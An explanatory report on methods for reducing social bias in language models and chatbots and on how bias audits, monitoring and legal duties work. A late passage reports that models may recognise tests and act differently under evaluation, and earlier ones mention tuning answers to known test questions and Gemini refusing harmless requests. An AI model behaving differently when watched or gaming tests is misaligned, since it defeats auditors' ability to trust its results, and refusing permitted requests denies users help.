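A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and a chatbot is a language model trained further to answer people. Both learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, and pick up the stereotypes in that text. Developers can reduce this bias cheaply, and several methods leave scores on general tests almost unchanged. It is less clear whether these methods work outside the tests researchers used to evaluate them.

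### Why the problem is different

Reweighting needs a table in which every record has a group and a label. Web text has neither, and Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, note that collections of it are too large to filter in fine detail. Developers can write extra training text that contradicts stereotypes, or write pairs of better and worse answers. But Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, point out that this data is expensive to produce and hard to extend to other languages and cultures.

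A chatbot's outputs are also open-ended. A bank whose model accepts or refuses applicants can count the acceptances and adjust the threshold, but a chatbot's career advice has no such threshold. The same model may also write stories, answer medical questions and screen job applicants. A person's sex should make no difference to an interview decision, but it often matters to medical advice. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) rejected training a large model from scratch for each use because this is not feasible at scale.

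Researchers mostly measure bias in two ways. In a decision test, they give the model applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and compare how often it approves them. In a question test, they check whether the model relies on a stereotype when it has no evidence. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from BBQ, the most widely used question test. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was asked which of two people sharing an office was productive, a jogger or a wheelchair user, and it chose the jogger.

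When a BBQ question gives too little information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that always gave this answer would be useless, so BBQ also includes questions with enough information to answer. A correction that teaches a model to refuse everything resembles levelling down, because it treats people equally by helping none of them.

The loss of accuracy is also harder to define for a model with many uses. Researchers usually report the change in general ability, measured by tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

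### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest correction is a sentence added to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, a chatbot from their employer, Anthropic, on 70 kinds of decision. Without a correction, it favoured some groups and disfavoured others in some kinds of decision. Adding instructions removed most of these differences. One instruction told the model how important it is that race, gender and age don't influence the decision. Such instructions add a few words per decision and require no training.

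*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested similar instructions on newer models and more realistic hiring tasks. In simple tests, the instructions kept gaps between groups close to zero. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared, even though every prompt still contained an anti-bias instruction.

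The gaps depended on the prompt's wording in ways an employer couldn't easily predict. When the prompt included details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over white ones by 6% to 9% if they answered only yes or no. Making the models write out their reasoning first removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

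Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused it, but deleting that language made little difference, so the cause is still unknown. An employer who assumed the model was biased against Black applicants and adjusted it to favour them would have widened the gap.

Reading the model's explanations wouldn't have revealed the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when researchers changed only the signs of the candidate's race or sex. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex. An employer can find this kind of bias only by comparing decisions across many applications.

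Every realistic prompt included an instruction, so we can't tell from these experiments how large the gaps would have been without one. Instructions may still have helped, and they take little effort to add, so they are worth including. But a good result in a simple test is weak evidence that instructions will be enough in a real hiring system.

### Why removing names is not enough

An employer could instead delete names from the résumés, so the model has no obvious sign of a candidate's race or sex. This fails for much the same reason that deleting the sex column from the Adult dataset fails.

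In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote a plain résumé for each of 100 jobs in Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. For instance, some candidates spoke Malay or Tamil, and some built computers or baked pastries. The qualifications stayed the same, and none of the 4,100 résumés gave a name.

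The models could easily infer the candidates' ethnicity and sex. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.13 when the researchers removed all the added details. Languages revealed ethnicity, and hobbies and activities revealed sex.

Tan and colleagues asked 18 models to choose between each altered résumé and the plain one. On average, the most successful group won about 6.5 percentage points more often than the least successful. Chinese men did best overall, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to do worst. Asking for a short explanation raised the average gap to 7.2 points, although the gap narrowed in some models.

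Part of the gap could reflect differences in usefulness. A robotics club may suggest technical skill, and Mandarin could help with customers in a mostly Chinese city even if the job advert doesn't ask for it. The added details were deliberately stereotypical, so the gap isn't an estimate of discrimination in real hiring. Still, the groups ranked in a similar order across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which is hard to explain by usefulness alone.

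Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem with American colleges. When they removed names but added membership of an alumni group, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An employer could delete colleges and languages as well, but would lose information that is sometimes relevant to the job.

### Editing the model's activations

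Karvonen and Marks therefore left the résumés alone and changed what the model does with them. As a language model reads, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Information about race tends to lie along a particular direction in these lists, and their method neutralizes it in four steps:

1. Give the model short texts that describe people of two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average the activations for each group.
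2. Subtract one average from the other. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a real résumé, replace each activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is v's position along the direction.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for white candidates and (1, 1) for Black candidates. The averages differ only in the first number, and the midpoint is 2. If two equally qualified candidates had activations of (2.8, 5) and (1.2, 5), the method would change both to (2, 5). The second number, which might represent something about their experience, doesn't change. A real model has thousands of numbers per activation, and the method makes this edit in every layer, for both race and sex.

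In the realistic hiring tests, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1%, and they never exceeded 2.5%. The researchers had found the directions using short artificial scenarios, yet the edit worked on real résumés and also reduced the bias caused by college names. This suggests that the edit acts on the model's general representation of race, not just on the effect of particular names.

The loss of ability depended on the model:

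| Model | MMLU score before | MMLU score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Three of these losses are small, but a loss of 3.7 points is large if the same model is also used for other tasks. A simpler edit, setting the position along the direction to zero, damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

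The edit requires access to the inside of the model. Karvonen and Marks tested it only on open models, which anyone can download. A company that uses a closed chatbot would have to ask the developer to make the edit. The edit could also do harm in a medical chatbot, where a patient's sex may matter, and an MMLU score might not reveal that harm. But because the edit happens while the model runs, a developer could switch it on for hiring and leave it off elsewhere.

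### Fine-tuning on a small scale

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison, then at OpenAI, showed that it can take very few examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, on answers that a hired professional wrote to 80 questions. Seventy of the questions were on broad topics, and 10 were on subjects GPT-3 handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

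Raters who didn't know which model had written a text judged that the fine-tuned model followed the intended values more closely. On most tests of ability, the largest version stayed within 1% of its original score. Training on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxic language less than training on the 80 answers did, so the content of the answers mattered as well as the quality of the writing.

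Some stereotypes changed instead of disappearing. The words the original model most typically used for Jewish people included derogatory ones, while the fine-tuned model's included "intelligence". Solaiman and Dennison also chose the values themselves, from an American point of view. Writing 80 answers takes little work, but agreeing on what they should say for every country that uses the model is much harder.

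Later researchers fine-tuned fewer of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers in it. Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) reduced gender bias in GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, by updating less than 1% of its parameters. In *I CAN Debias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose which parameters to update by comparing cases in which a model gave a stereotyped answer with cases in which it avoided one. They find the small units in the network whose responses reliably differ between the two, and fine-tune only those units.

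This fine-tuning changed only 6 to 12 million parameters in each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion. Accuracy on BBQ rose from 67–76% to 97–98%, and general ability rose slightly. Training every parameter on the same examples raised BBQ accuracy to nearly 100%, but general ability fell to about 30%. When the training examples left out questions with enough information to answer, the models learned to refuse too often. Fine-tuning is therefore cheap only if the developer restricts it carefully and checks for both problems.

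The near-perfect scores are also partly due to the similarity of the training and test questions, which both came from BBQ. On a test of implicit bias in a different format, scores rose by 2 to 9 points. They hardly changed on open-ended questions, but the original models already scored above 90% there and had little room to improve.

Lan and colleagues do without an annotated dataset. They reveal the model's associations by having it complete sentences about, for example, a young woman who works in a hospital, then fine-tune it to make the same predictions whichever group the sentence mentions. On a test of paired sentences, where 50% means no overall preference for the stereotypical version, Llama-2's score fell from 60.3% to 54.1% for gender and from 67.6% to 55.6% for race. The method also worked in French. However, Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the other models in these tests are even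 older and smaller. Identical predictions are also the wrong goal for some sentences, such as those about pregnancy.

### Asking the model to correct itself

A chatbot can also check its own answer for bias and write a new one. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, tried this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six bias tests and two ability tests. Every model performed worse when asked for a correction, with its average score falling by 6.5 to 13.5 points.

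Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.5 points. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81.8% to 67.2%, so asking it to look for bias made it abandon correct answers that had nothing to do with bias. In a separate experiment, the researchers started the models' reasoning with a stereotype. In 12% to 33% of cases the models wrote a word such as "wait" or "but", as if about to object, but they usually went on to justify the stereotype.

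Feng and colleagues then trained models to correct themselves, using about 20,000 examples. The training raised the average for Llama's first answers from 52.3 to 81.4. Having the model revise those answers added only 0.1, so a developer could skip the revision with almost no loss.

More specific instructions may make self-correction work without much training. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts five techniques psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype in its answer, considers why it may be inaccurate, and replaces it with something the evidence supports. The researchers tested the approach on Llama-3.1-8B and two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B.

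On all three models, guided revision ranked above eleven existing methods, and it worked with or without prior fine-tuning on 600 examples. Fine-tuning alone gave much smaller gains. Guided revision also preserved reasoning scores, whereas some rival methods that reached similarly low bias made the model much worse at reasoning, possibly because they train models to give vague answers or refuse.

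Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so model size can't fully explain why one found harm and the other a benefit. The step-by-step directions probably helped, but the studies also scored their tests differently. Raj and colleagues admit they can't tell whether the model handles stereotypes differently or has become better at producing the kind of answer the tests reward. They didn't test conversations. Unlike fine-tuning, revision also adds computation to every response, because the model has to write at least two answers.

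### Comparing the methods on the same tests

*BiasFreeBench* puts eight methods through the same two tests, one with short BBQ questions and one with five-turn conversations. The score is the share of answers without a stereotype. These are averages for four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the last column gives the change in accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test:

| Method | Short questions | Conversations | Change in reading accuracy |
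|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58% | 69% | – |
| Warn the model about bias | 66% | 91% | Not tested |
| Have it recheck its answer | 75% | 87% | Not tested |
| Have it rewrite the question first | 88% | 76% | Not tested |
| Have it reason step by step to avoid bias | 81% | 95% | Not tested |
| Fine-tune on answers that contradict stereotypes | 56% | 74% | −0.1 points |
| Fine-tune on pairs of better and worse answers | 62% | 74% | −0.1 points |
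| Train a biased copy and subtract what it learned | 83% | 74% | −14.9 points |
| Train for helpfulness and harmlessness | 44% | 60% | +0.5 points |

Instructions worked better than training overall, though the best instruction depended on the test. Rewriting the question worked well for short questions, but in long conversations it sometimes changed the meaning. Two kinds of fine-tuning barely reduced the models' abilities but removed little bias. Subtracting a biased copy of the model removed far more bias on the short questions, but it reduced reading accuracy too much for most uses. Training for helpfulness made bias worse, perhaps because it trained the models to give a definite answer when they should have answered that they couldn't tell.

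The comparison may make instructions look better than they are, because the researchers checked whether training reduced general ability but not whether instructions did. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, an instruction lowered Llama's mathematics score.

The scoring is also generous. An answer counts as free of bias if it names the person who doesn't fit the stereotype, even when there is no evidence for that choice either. A model that chose between the jogger and the wheelchair user at random would score about 50%. This may help explain why results for Llama-3.1-8B conflict. On BBQ, rechecking raised the model's score from 52% to 83% in *BiasFreeBench*, but Feng and colleagues measured accuracy and saw it fall from 70% to 50%. Switching from the stereotyped guess to the other one would improve the *BiasFreeBench* score but not accuracy, because both guesses are unsupported.

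Small models may also be a poor guide to the best chatbots. Instructions reduced bias more in larger Qwen2.5 models than in smaller ones. Yet in realistic hiring tasks, instructions weren't enough for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models in 2025. Question tests and decision tests seem to detect different things. A chatbot can recognize a stereotype in a question about a wheelchair user and still favour one group slightly across thousands of résumés.

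The newest evidence on large commercial models concerns how bias persists despite instructions and anonymization. The most promising results for internal edits and fine-tuning come from open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and those for guided revision come from models with up to 70 billion. None of these studies covers the leading companies' latest models, so it is unknown whether these methods would be as cheap or as effective on them.

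### Side effects of correction

A correction can also harm the people it is meant to protect. Developers have long tried to stop language models from producing insults and slurs. Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied four methods of doing this to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on harmless tweets. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

One correction method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless tweets in English typical of white Americans, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before correction, perplexity on tweets in African-American English was about three times that on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. At the strongest setting of another method, the ratio rose to almost 400.

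The cause was bias in the data used for the correction, which consisted of comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Labellers who didn't know African-American English often mistook it for abuse, and many abusive comments mention the minorities they attack. The methods therefore steered the model away from the dialect and from mentions of minorities as well as from abuse. Xu, Pathak and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect might have to change how they write to get a useful answer. Welbl and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, also found that reducing toxicity made models worse at handling text about marginalized groups or in their dialects.

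GPT-2 is far weaker than today's chatbots, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of their size in current systems. But any correction trained on human judgments of what is offensive can reproduce the same mistake.

Image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes, for instance by drawing most doctors as white men. Developers can counter this by making the people in the images more varied. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War, and of American founding fathers who weren't white. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while the company worked on a fix. Google said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

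Making the people in generated images more diverse is reasonable when a user asks for a picture of a doctor, but it produces an inaccurate image when they ask for a particular historical group. A bank that adjusts a lending model only needs to check how the change affects loans, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to look, preferably before release, for requests where a sensible correction gives the wrong answer.

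## What does a full bias audit before release consist of?

A full bias audit begins before anyone tests the model and continues after its release. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), all but one of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* for companies that audit their own systems. The auditors define the system's purpose, map the people and components involved, collect documents, run tests, and decide with the developers what to do about the results. Most of this work isn't testing, and the paper describes it as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

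### The use, the people affected and the limits

Auditors start with how a model will be used, because the harm its bias can do depends on that use. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with two invented clients, one who wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles and one who wants a model that screens for child abuse. If the screening model raises a false alarm, officials may separate a family, and if it misses a case, a child may die. The photo booth seems less risky, but it could still fail autistic people whose expressions differ, or people from cultures with other norms about smiling in photographs. Auditors are more likely to notice this by asking who will use the booth than by testing it on a standard set of pictures.

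Raji and colleagues organize these questions using failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace and other safety-critical industries. Auditors list the ways the system could fail, rate each failure by likelihood and severity, and test the worst ones first. Independent experts and people from marginalized groups should help, because developers often can't see their own assumptions.

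Auditors should also choose the fairness measures and limits before they see any results. When base rates differ between groups, a model that looks unfair on one measure may look fair on another, so a company that chooses afterwards can pick the more flattering measure. For a program that selects job applicants for interview, the audit plan might require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 and require the program to select at least 70% of the qualified applicants in every group. The plan should also state what happens if a group has too few people to tell whether the program meets these limits.

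Raji and colleagues don't specify how much disparity is acceptable. They note that safety engineers usually define a level of tolerable risk, and suggest that auditors could develop similar standards for fairness. Any such limit is a judgment about harm, so the company should record who set it and why.

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that a chatbot has too many uses for anyone to prescribe fair outcomes for all of them, but that the process can be specified. They give separate obligations to the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The split makes sense in hiring, where only the employer knows which instructions and job adverts the chatbot will receive, and only the provider knows how it was trained.

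### The data, the labels and the access auditors need

The auditors next find out who is in the data, who labeled it and what the labels measure. Two standard documents that help are the datasheet, which describes how a dataset was collected and what it contains, and the model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. In the photo-booth example, the developers train the smile detector on CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs used in several experiments above. Its datasheet shows that 78% of the people are 45 or younger, which is a reason to test the booth on older customers.

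Auditors also interview the engineers, because a decision that seemed reasonable to the person who made it can cause trouble in the finished system. Predicting the cost of care probably seemed a reasonable way to find sick patients, but an auditor who asked about that label could have found the problem before any hospital used the algorithm.

Auditors from outside the company often can't do any of this. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare the kinds of access a company can give them:

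| Access | What the auditor can do | Possible use in a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see the outputs | Compare results by group, or change only the applicant's name |
| White-box | Inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it | Check whether the model infers race or sex |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Find missing groups and badly chosen labels |

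Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A company that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

In one of their examples, an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only try examples and look for pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor check whether a simple program can tell conservative users from liberal ones using the chatbot's activations. If it can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't treat them differently. If it can, the chatbot may still treat them the same, since a model can represent a person's politics or race without using it in a particular decision.

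*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it works with any type of model, exposes fewer of the company's secrets, and tests the system people will use. This and Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access isn't enough can both be true, since a minimum may be insufficient. For a model that scores people, black-box tests on good data can measure a gap between groups directly. The documents matter more for such a model than its internal workings, because results measured against a bad label can look fair.

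Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their programs on the company's servers, or work in a secure room on site, as international nuclear inspectors do. Confidentiality contracts like those in financial auditing would add legal protection. A company's own auditors already have full access, but they work for an organization that wants to release the product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and see internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks.

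### Results by group

Suppose the interview program selects 30% of men and 22% of women. The impact ratio is 0.22/0.30, or 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. This result is weaker evidence of bias if few people were tested.

The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one sample to another. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is

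√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

| | Larger test | Smaller test |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 120 of 400 | 15 of 50 |
| Women selected | 66 of 300 | 11 of 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gap | 8 points | 8 points |
| Standard error | 3.3 points | 8.7 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 1.5 to 14.5 points | −9 to 25 points |

If the program treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than 2% of the larger tests but more than a third of the smaller ones. The smaller test therefore can't show whether the program is biased. The program might favour men by as much as 25 points or women by as much as 9.

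If an audit counts only statistically significant gaps as failures, a company can pass by testing fewer people. With 50 people in each group, the audit would miss a true gap of 8 percentage points about 85% of the time. If the audit instead counts every impact ratio below 0.8 as a failure, fair programs will often fail. When both groups have a true selection rate of 26%, a test with 50 people in each will put one group's ratio below 0.8 about half the time. An audit therefore needs a third verdict, "not enough evidence", which requires the company to gather more.

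To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point gap, the auditors need about 470 people in each group. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. Samples this large are harder to get for combinations of groups. Two sexes and four racial groups make eight combinations, and if the smallest contains 3% of applicants, finding 470 of its members takes nearly 16,000 applications. Comparing recall takes even more applications, because only the qualified applicants count.

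Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Eight groups can be paired in 28 ways, so at the usual 5% significance level a completely fair program would fail 1.4 comparisons on average. The auditors should name the main comparisons in advance and check any other suspicious gap on new data.

If auditors report only the largest gap, very small groups can dominate the result. For one model that Narla tested on the COMPAS data, the largest difference in error rates between racial groups was 100 percentage points, but it fell to 30 points when groups of fewer than 30 people were excluded. Auditors can still assess these small groups by combining several years of records, collecting extra cases from the smallest groups, reading individual decisions closely, or making their own test cases.

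### Realistic use and paired inputs

An auditor can test a model with pairs of inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, as in the hiring tests of language models. If the results differ consistently, that sign is the cause. The auditor can make as many pairs as necessary, even for a group with few real applicants. Paired tests won't find every bias, though. A model trained to predict the cost of care could give the same score to two patients who differ only in race and still underrate Black patients' need for care, because their records show less spending.

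The audit's inputs should match real use as closely as possible. The hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found appeared only with realistic prompts, so an employer should test the exact instructions, job adverts and selection rate it plans to use.

A chatbot's bias often affects its own user. In the OpenAI study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's name, which it can store from earlier chats. They took the first message from real conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. A second language model compared the answers and judged whether they differed in a way that reinforced a harmful stereotype, for example by advising John to become a doctor and Mary a nurse.

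Chatbots' answers vary even for the same user, so some of these differences are due to chance. The researchers therefore took the rate of pairs that fitted a stereotype and subtracted the rate of pairs that reversed one, such as by advising John to be the nurse. If 3% of pairs fitted a stereotype and 2% reversed one, the net rate would be 1%.

One request asked for 5 project ideas for "ECE", which can mean a field of education or engineering. How often the answers were about education rather than engineering varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. A test with a few hand-picked questions could easily miss a bias like this. The study covered millions of chats, six models and 66 common tasks.

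Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. Rates were highest when users asked for a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The accuracy and clarity of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. These rates are low, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 stereotypes in every million answers.

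Eloundou and colleagues also found that gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after the final training that steers models towards preferred answers. But in the comparison of eight methods described earlier, training small models to be helpful and harmless made stereotyped answers more common. The models and tests were very different, so auditors should test the finished product instead of assuming that this kind of training reduces or increases bias.

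The results are less certain for race than for gender, because the second model's judgments matched human raters' less closely. The 66 tasks covered only about a third of requests. The method also doesn't account for differences in how people write, and it tests only the first answer in a conversation. Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because the chats are private, though they can apply the method to other chatbots.

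A model may also recognize that it is being tested. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* goes too far in treating the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to match real behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model linked its awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). These weren't bias audits, and cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Still, a model that suspects a test might treat paired résumés more carefully than real ones. Inputs taken from real use, like OpenAI's, are probably harder to recognize as tests.

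### Correction, retesting and the decision to release

If the model fails, the developers correct it and the auditors repeat the tests on data that played no part in the correction. The auditors should report overall performance and the results for each group, because a ratio between groups can improve for bad reasons. In Narla's consumer-loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Correction brought the ratio to 0.97, close to parity, by making the model predict far more defaults in every income group.

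The auditors and developers then agree on a plan for the remaining problems. Raji and colleagues suggest that the photo-booth company could train on more varied faces, turn on the smile trigger only if the customer agrees, and then release the product. The child-abuse model might have to be delayed or cancelled.

Under this procedure, the company's leaders make the final decision on release. If they can ignore a failed test without giving a reason, the audit does not constrain the release. Raji and colleagues propose a partial safeguard borrowed from medical device makers, which is to keep a file of every important document and decision so that someone can later work out who knew what and why the company went ahead.

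### Publishing the results

Publication lets customers compare products and gives companies a reason to improve them. The best-known example began in 2018, when Buolamwini and Gebru published error rates for three commercial products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies' updated versions on the same set of faces. The errors for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results, had fallen sharply:

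| Product | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |

Overall error also fell, by about 6 to 8 percentage points, so the companies narrowed the gap without losing accuracy. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. This suggests that naming companies made a difference, although nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's earlier products for comparison. Because the same faces were reused, a company could also improve more on the test than in ordinary use. A lower error rate also leaves open whether software should guess people's sex at all.

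AI companies now publish system cards, which are long reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. One recent card from Anthropic lists three tests under "bias and integrity": political even-handedness, election integrity and BBQ, the question test described earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing political views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists bias and integrity among its standard safety evaluations.

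OpenAI has also built an automated test of political bias and, according to Fox News, reported significantly less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. The safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, puts the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws first.

Political even-handedness matters in a chatbot that millions of people consult, but it is separate from how the chatbot treats people of different races, sexes or ages. Of the three tests on Anthropic's list, only BBQ covers that treatment directly, and it tests for stereotypes rather than comparing decisions. It doesn't show an employer how often the model would select equally qualified men and women for interviews. The employer has to run that test itself or ask the developer for it.

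### Monitoring after release

A model that passes the audit can become unfair later if the company retrains it, changes its instructions or starts serving different people. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the group comparisons on a schedule and after every major change. Some commercial software, such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, automatically recalculates bias measures on live data and sends an alert when one leaves its permitted range.

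Narla recommends adding up small excesses over time. Suppose the permitted gap is 10 percentage points, with one extra point of tolerance, and the monitor sends an alert when the total excess passes 10 points. If the gap is 14 points at every check, each check adds 3 points, and the total reaches 12 at the fourth check, which triggers an alert. A monitor that sent an alert only when a single gap reached 15 points would never send one in this case.

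Narla tested the monitor on 21 corrected models. It flagged nine almost immediately because correction had never brought their gaps below 10 points, though tiny groups inflated some of those gaps. One of these models had narrowed its gap from 29 points to 19, which an audit might have recorded as a success. The monitor flagged five more models after Narla simulated a return of bias, and it never flagged the other seven. Narla invented the size of the simulated change, so the test shows how the monitor works but not how often fairness deteriorates in practice.

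### What an audit costs

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that verifying an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost the supplier €3,000 to €7,500, or roughly 2% to 4% of the price. Meeting the act's requirements would cost another €6,000 to €7,000. These were forecasts by the body proposing the law, and they cover all of its requirements for such systems, not just those on bias.

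Test data could easily cost more than the verification. If the interview program needs 470 applicants in each of eight groups, and a recruiter spends 15 minutes judging whether each one is qualified, labeling alone takes 940 hours, or more than half a working year. A company that already has reliable labels avoids most of this work.

Access also affects how long an audit takes. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right code and settings to retrain a model often takes weeks or months, a delay auditors can avoid if the developer shares its own. Live trials are slower, and Amsterdam's lasted three months. Much of this work can be reused, so once a company has a labelled test set and a program that runs the comparisons, auditing the next version should cost much less than auditing the first.

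## When should correction and an audit be mandatory?

Three arguments support a legal duty to correct bias or to audit for it. Correction often takes few resources, uncorrected bias can do serious harm, and nobody can tell whether a correction worked without measuring its results. These arguments justify different duties, so a law could sensibly require an audit of a model without requiring any particular correction.

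### The argument from low cost

If a company could use a less biased model that predicts equally well, it needs a reason to keep the more biased one. US discrimination law includes a similar principle. It forbids disparate treatment, or deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute. In some areas, such as employment, it also forbids disparate impact, or using a neutral-looking practice without good reason when it has unequal effects.

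Suppose a woman sues an employer whose screening program selects 30% of men and 22% of women. As Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, explain, a disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The woman shows that the program selects women significantly less often than men.
2. The employer shows that the program serves a legitimate need, for example by finding people who do the job well.
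3. The woman shows that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that serves the same purpose with less unequal effect.

If the employer succeeds at step 2 and the woman fails at step 3, she loses.

Such alternatives are probably common when the practice is a model. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that accuracy alone can't justify the choice of a model, because developers can usually produce many equally accurate ones. Changing the features, the sample of training records or the random numbers used to start training can change who gets a loan while accuracy stays the same. Improving models won't necessarily remove these differences, because real models are still far from perfect, and complex models, which are often more accurate, are also more sensitive to arbitrary choices in training.

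When two models are equally accurate, a smaller gap between groups is a better reason for a bank to choose one than the fact that it would accept a particular applicant. An applicant rejected under one model could fairly ask why the bank didn't use the other, but switching would lead the bank to reject someone else, who could ask the same question.

### Who should search for the alternative?

Someone has to find the better model, and the claimant is badly placed to do it. Cen and colleagues describe a claimant who can't afford to train a comparable model and whose requests for the company's model and training data fail because the company says both are trade secrets. They propose a cheaper test, in which the claimant trains as few as seven small models and uses a formula to estimate how fair a large model could be at a given level of performance. The company must still hand over a small sample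 of its training data. So far the researchers have tried the test only on synthetic data and for demographic parity.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, would instead require the company to search for a less discriminatory model before it uses one. Developers already compare many versions for accuracy, so comparing their effects on different groups adds little work. This has some precedent. After the Supreme Court established the disparate-impact doctrine in 1971, some lower courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed, but a 1991 statute put the burden of showing an alternative on the worker.

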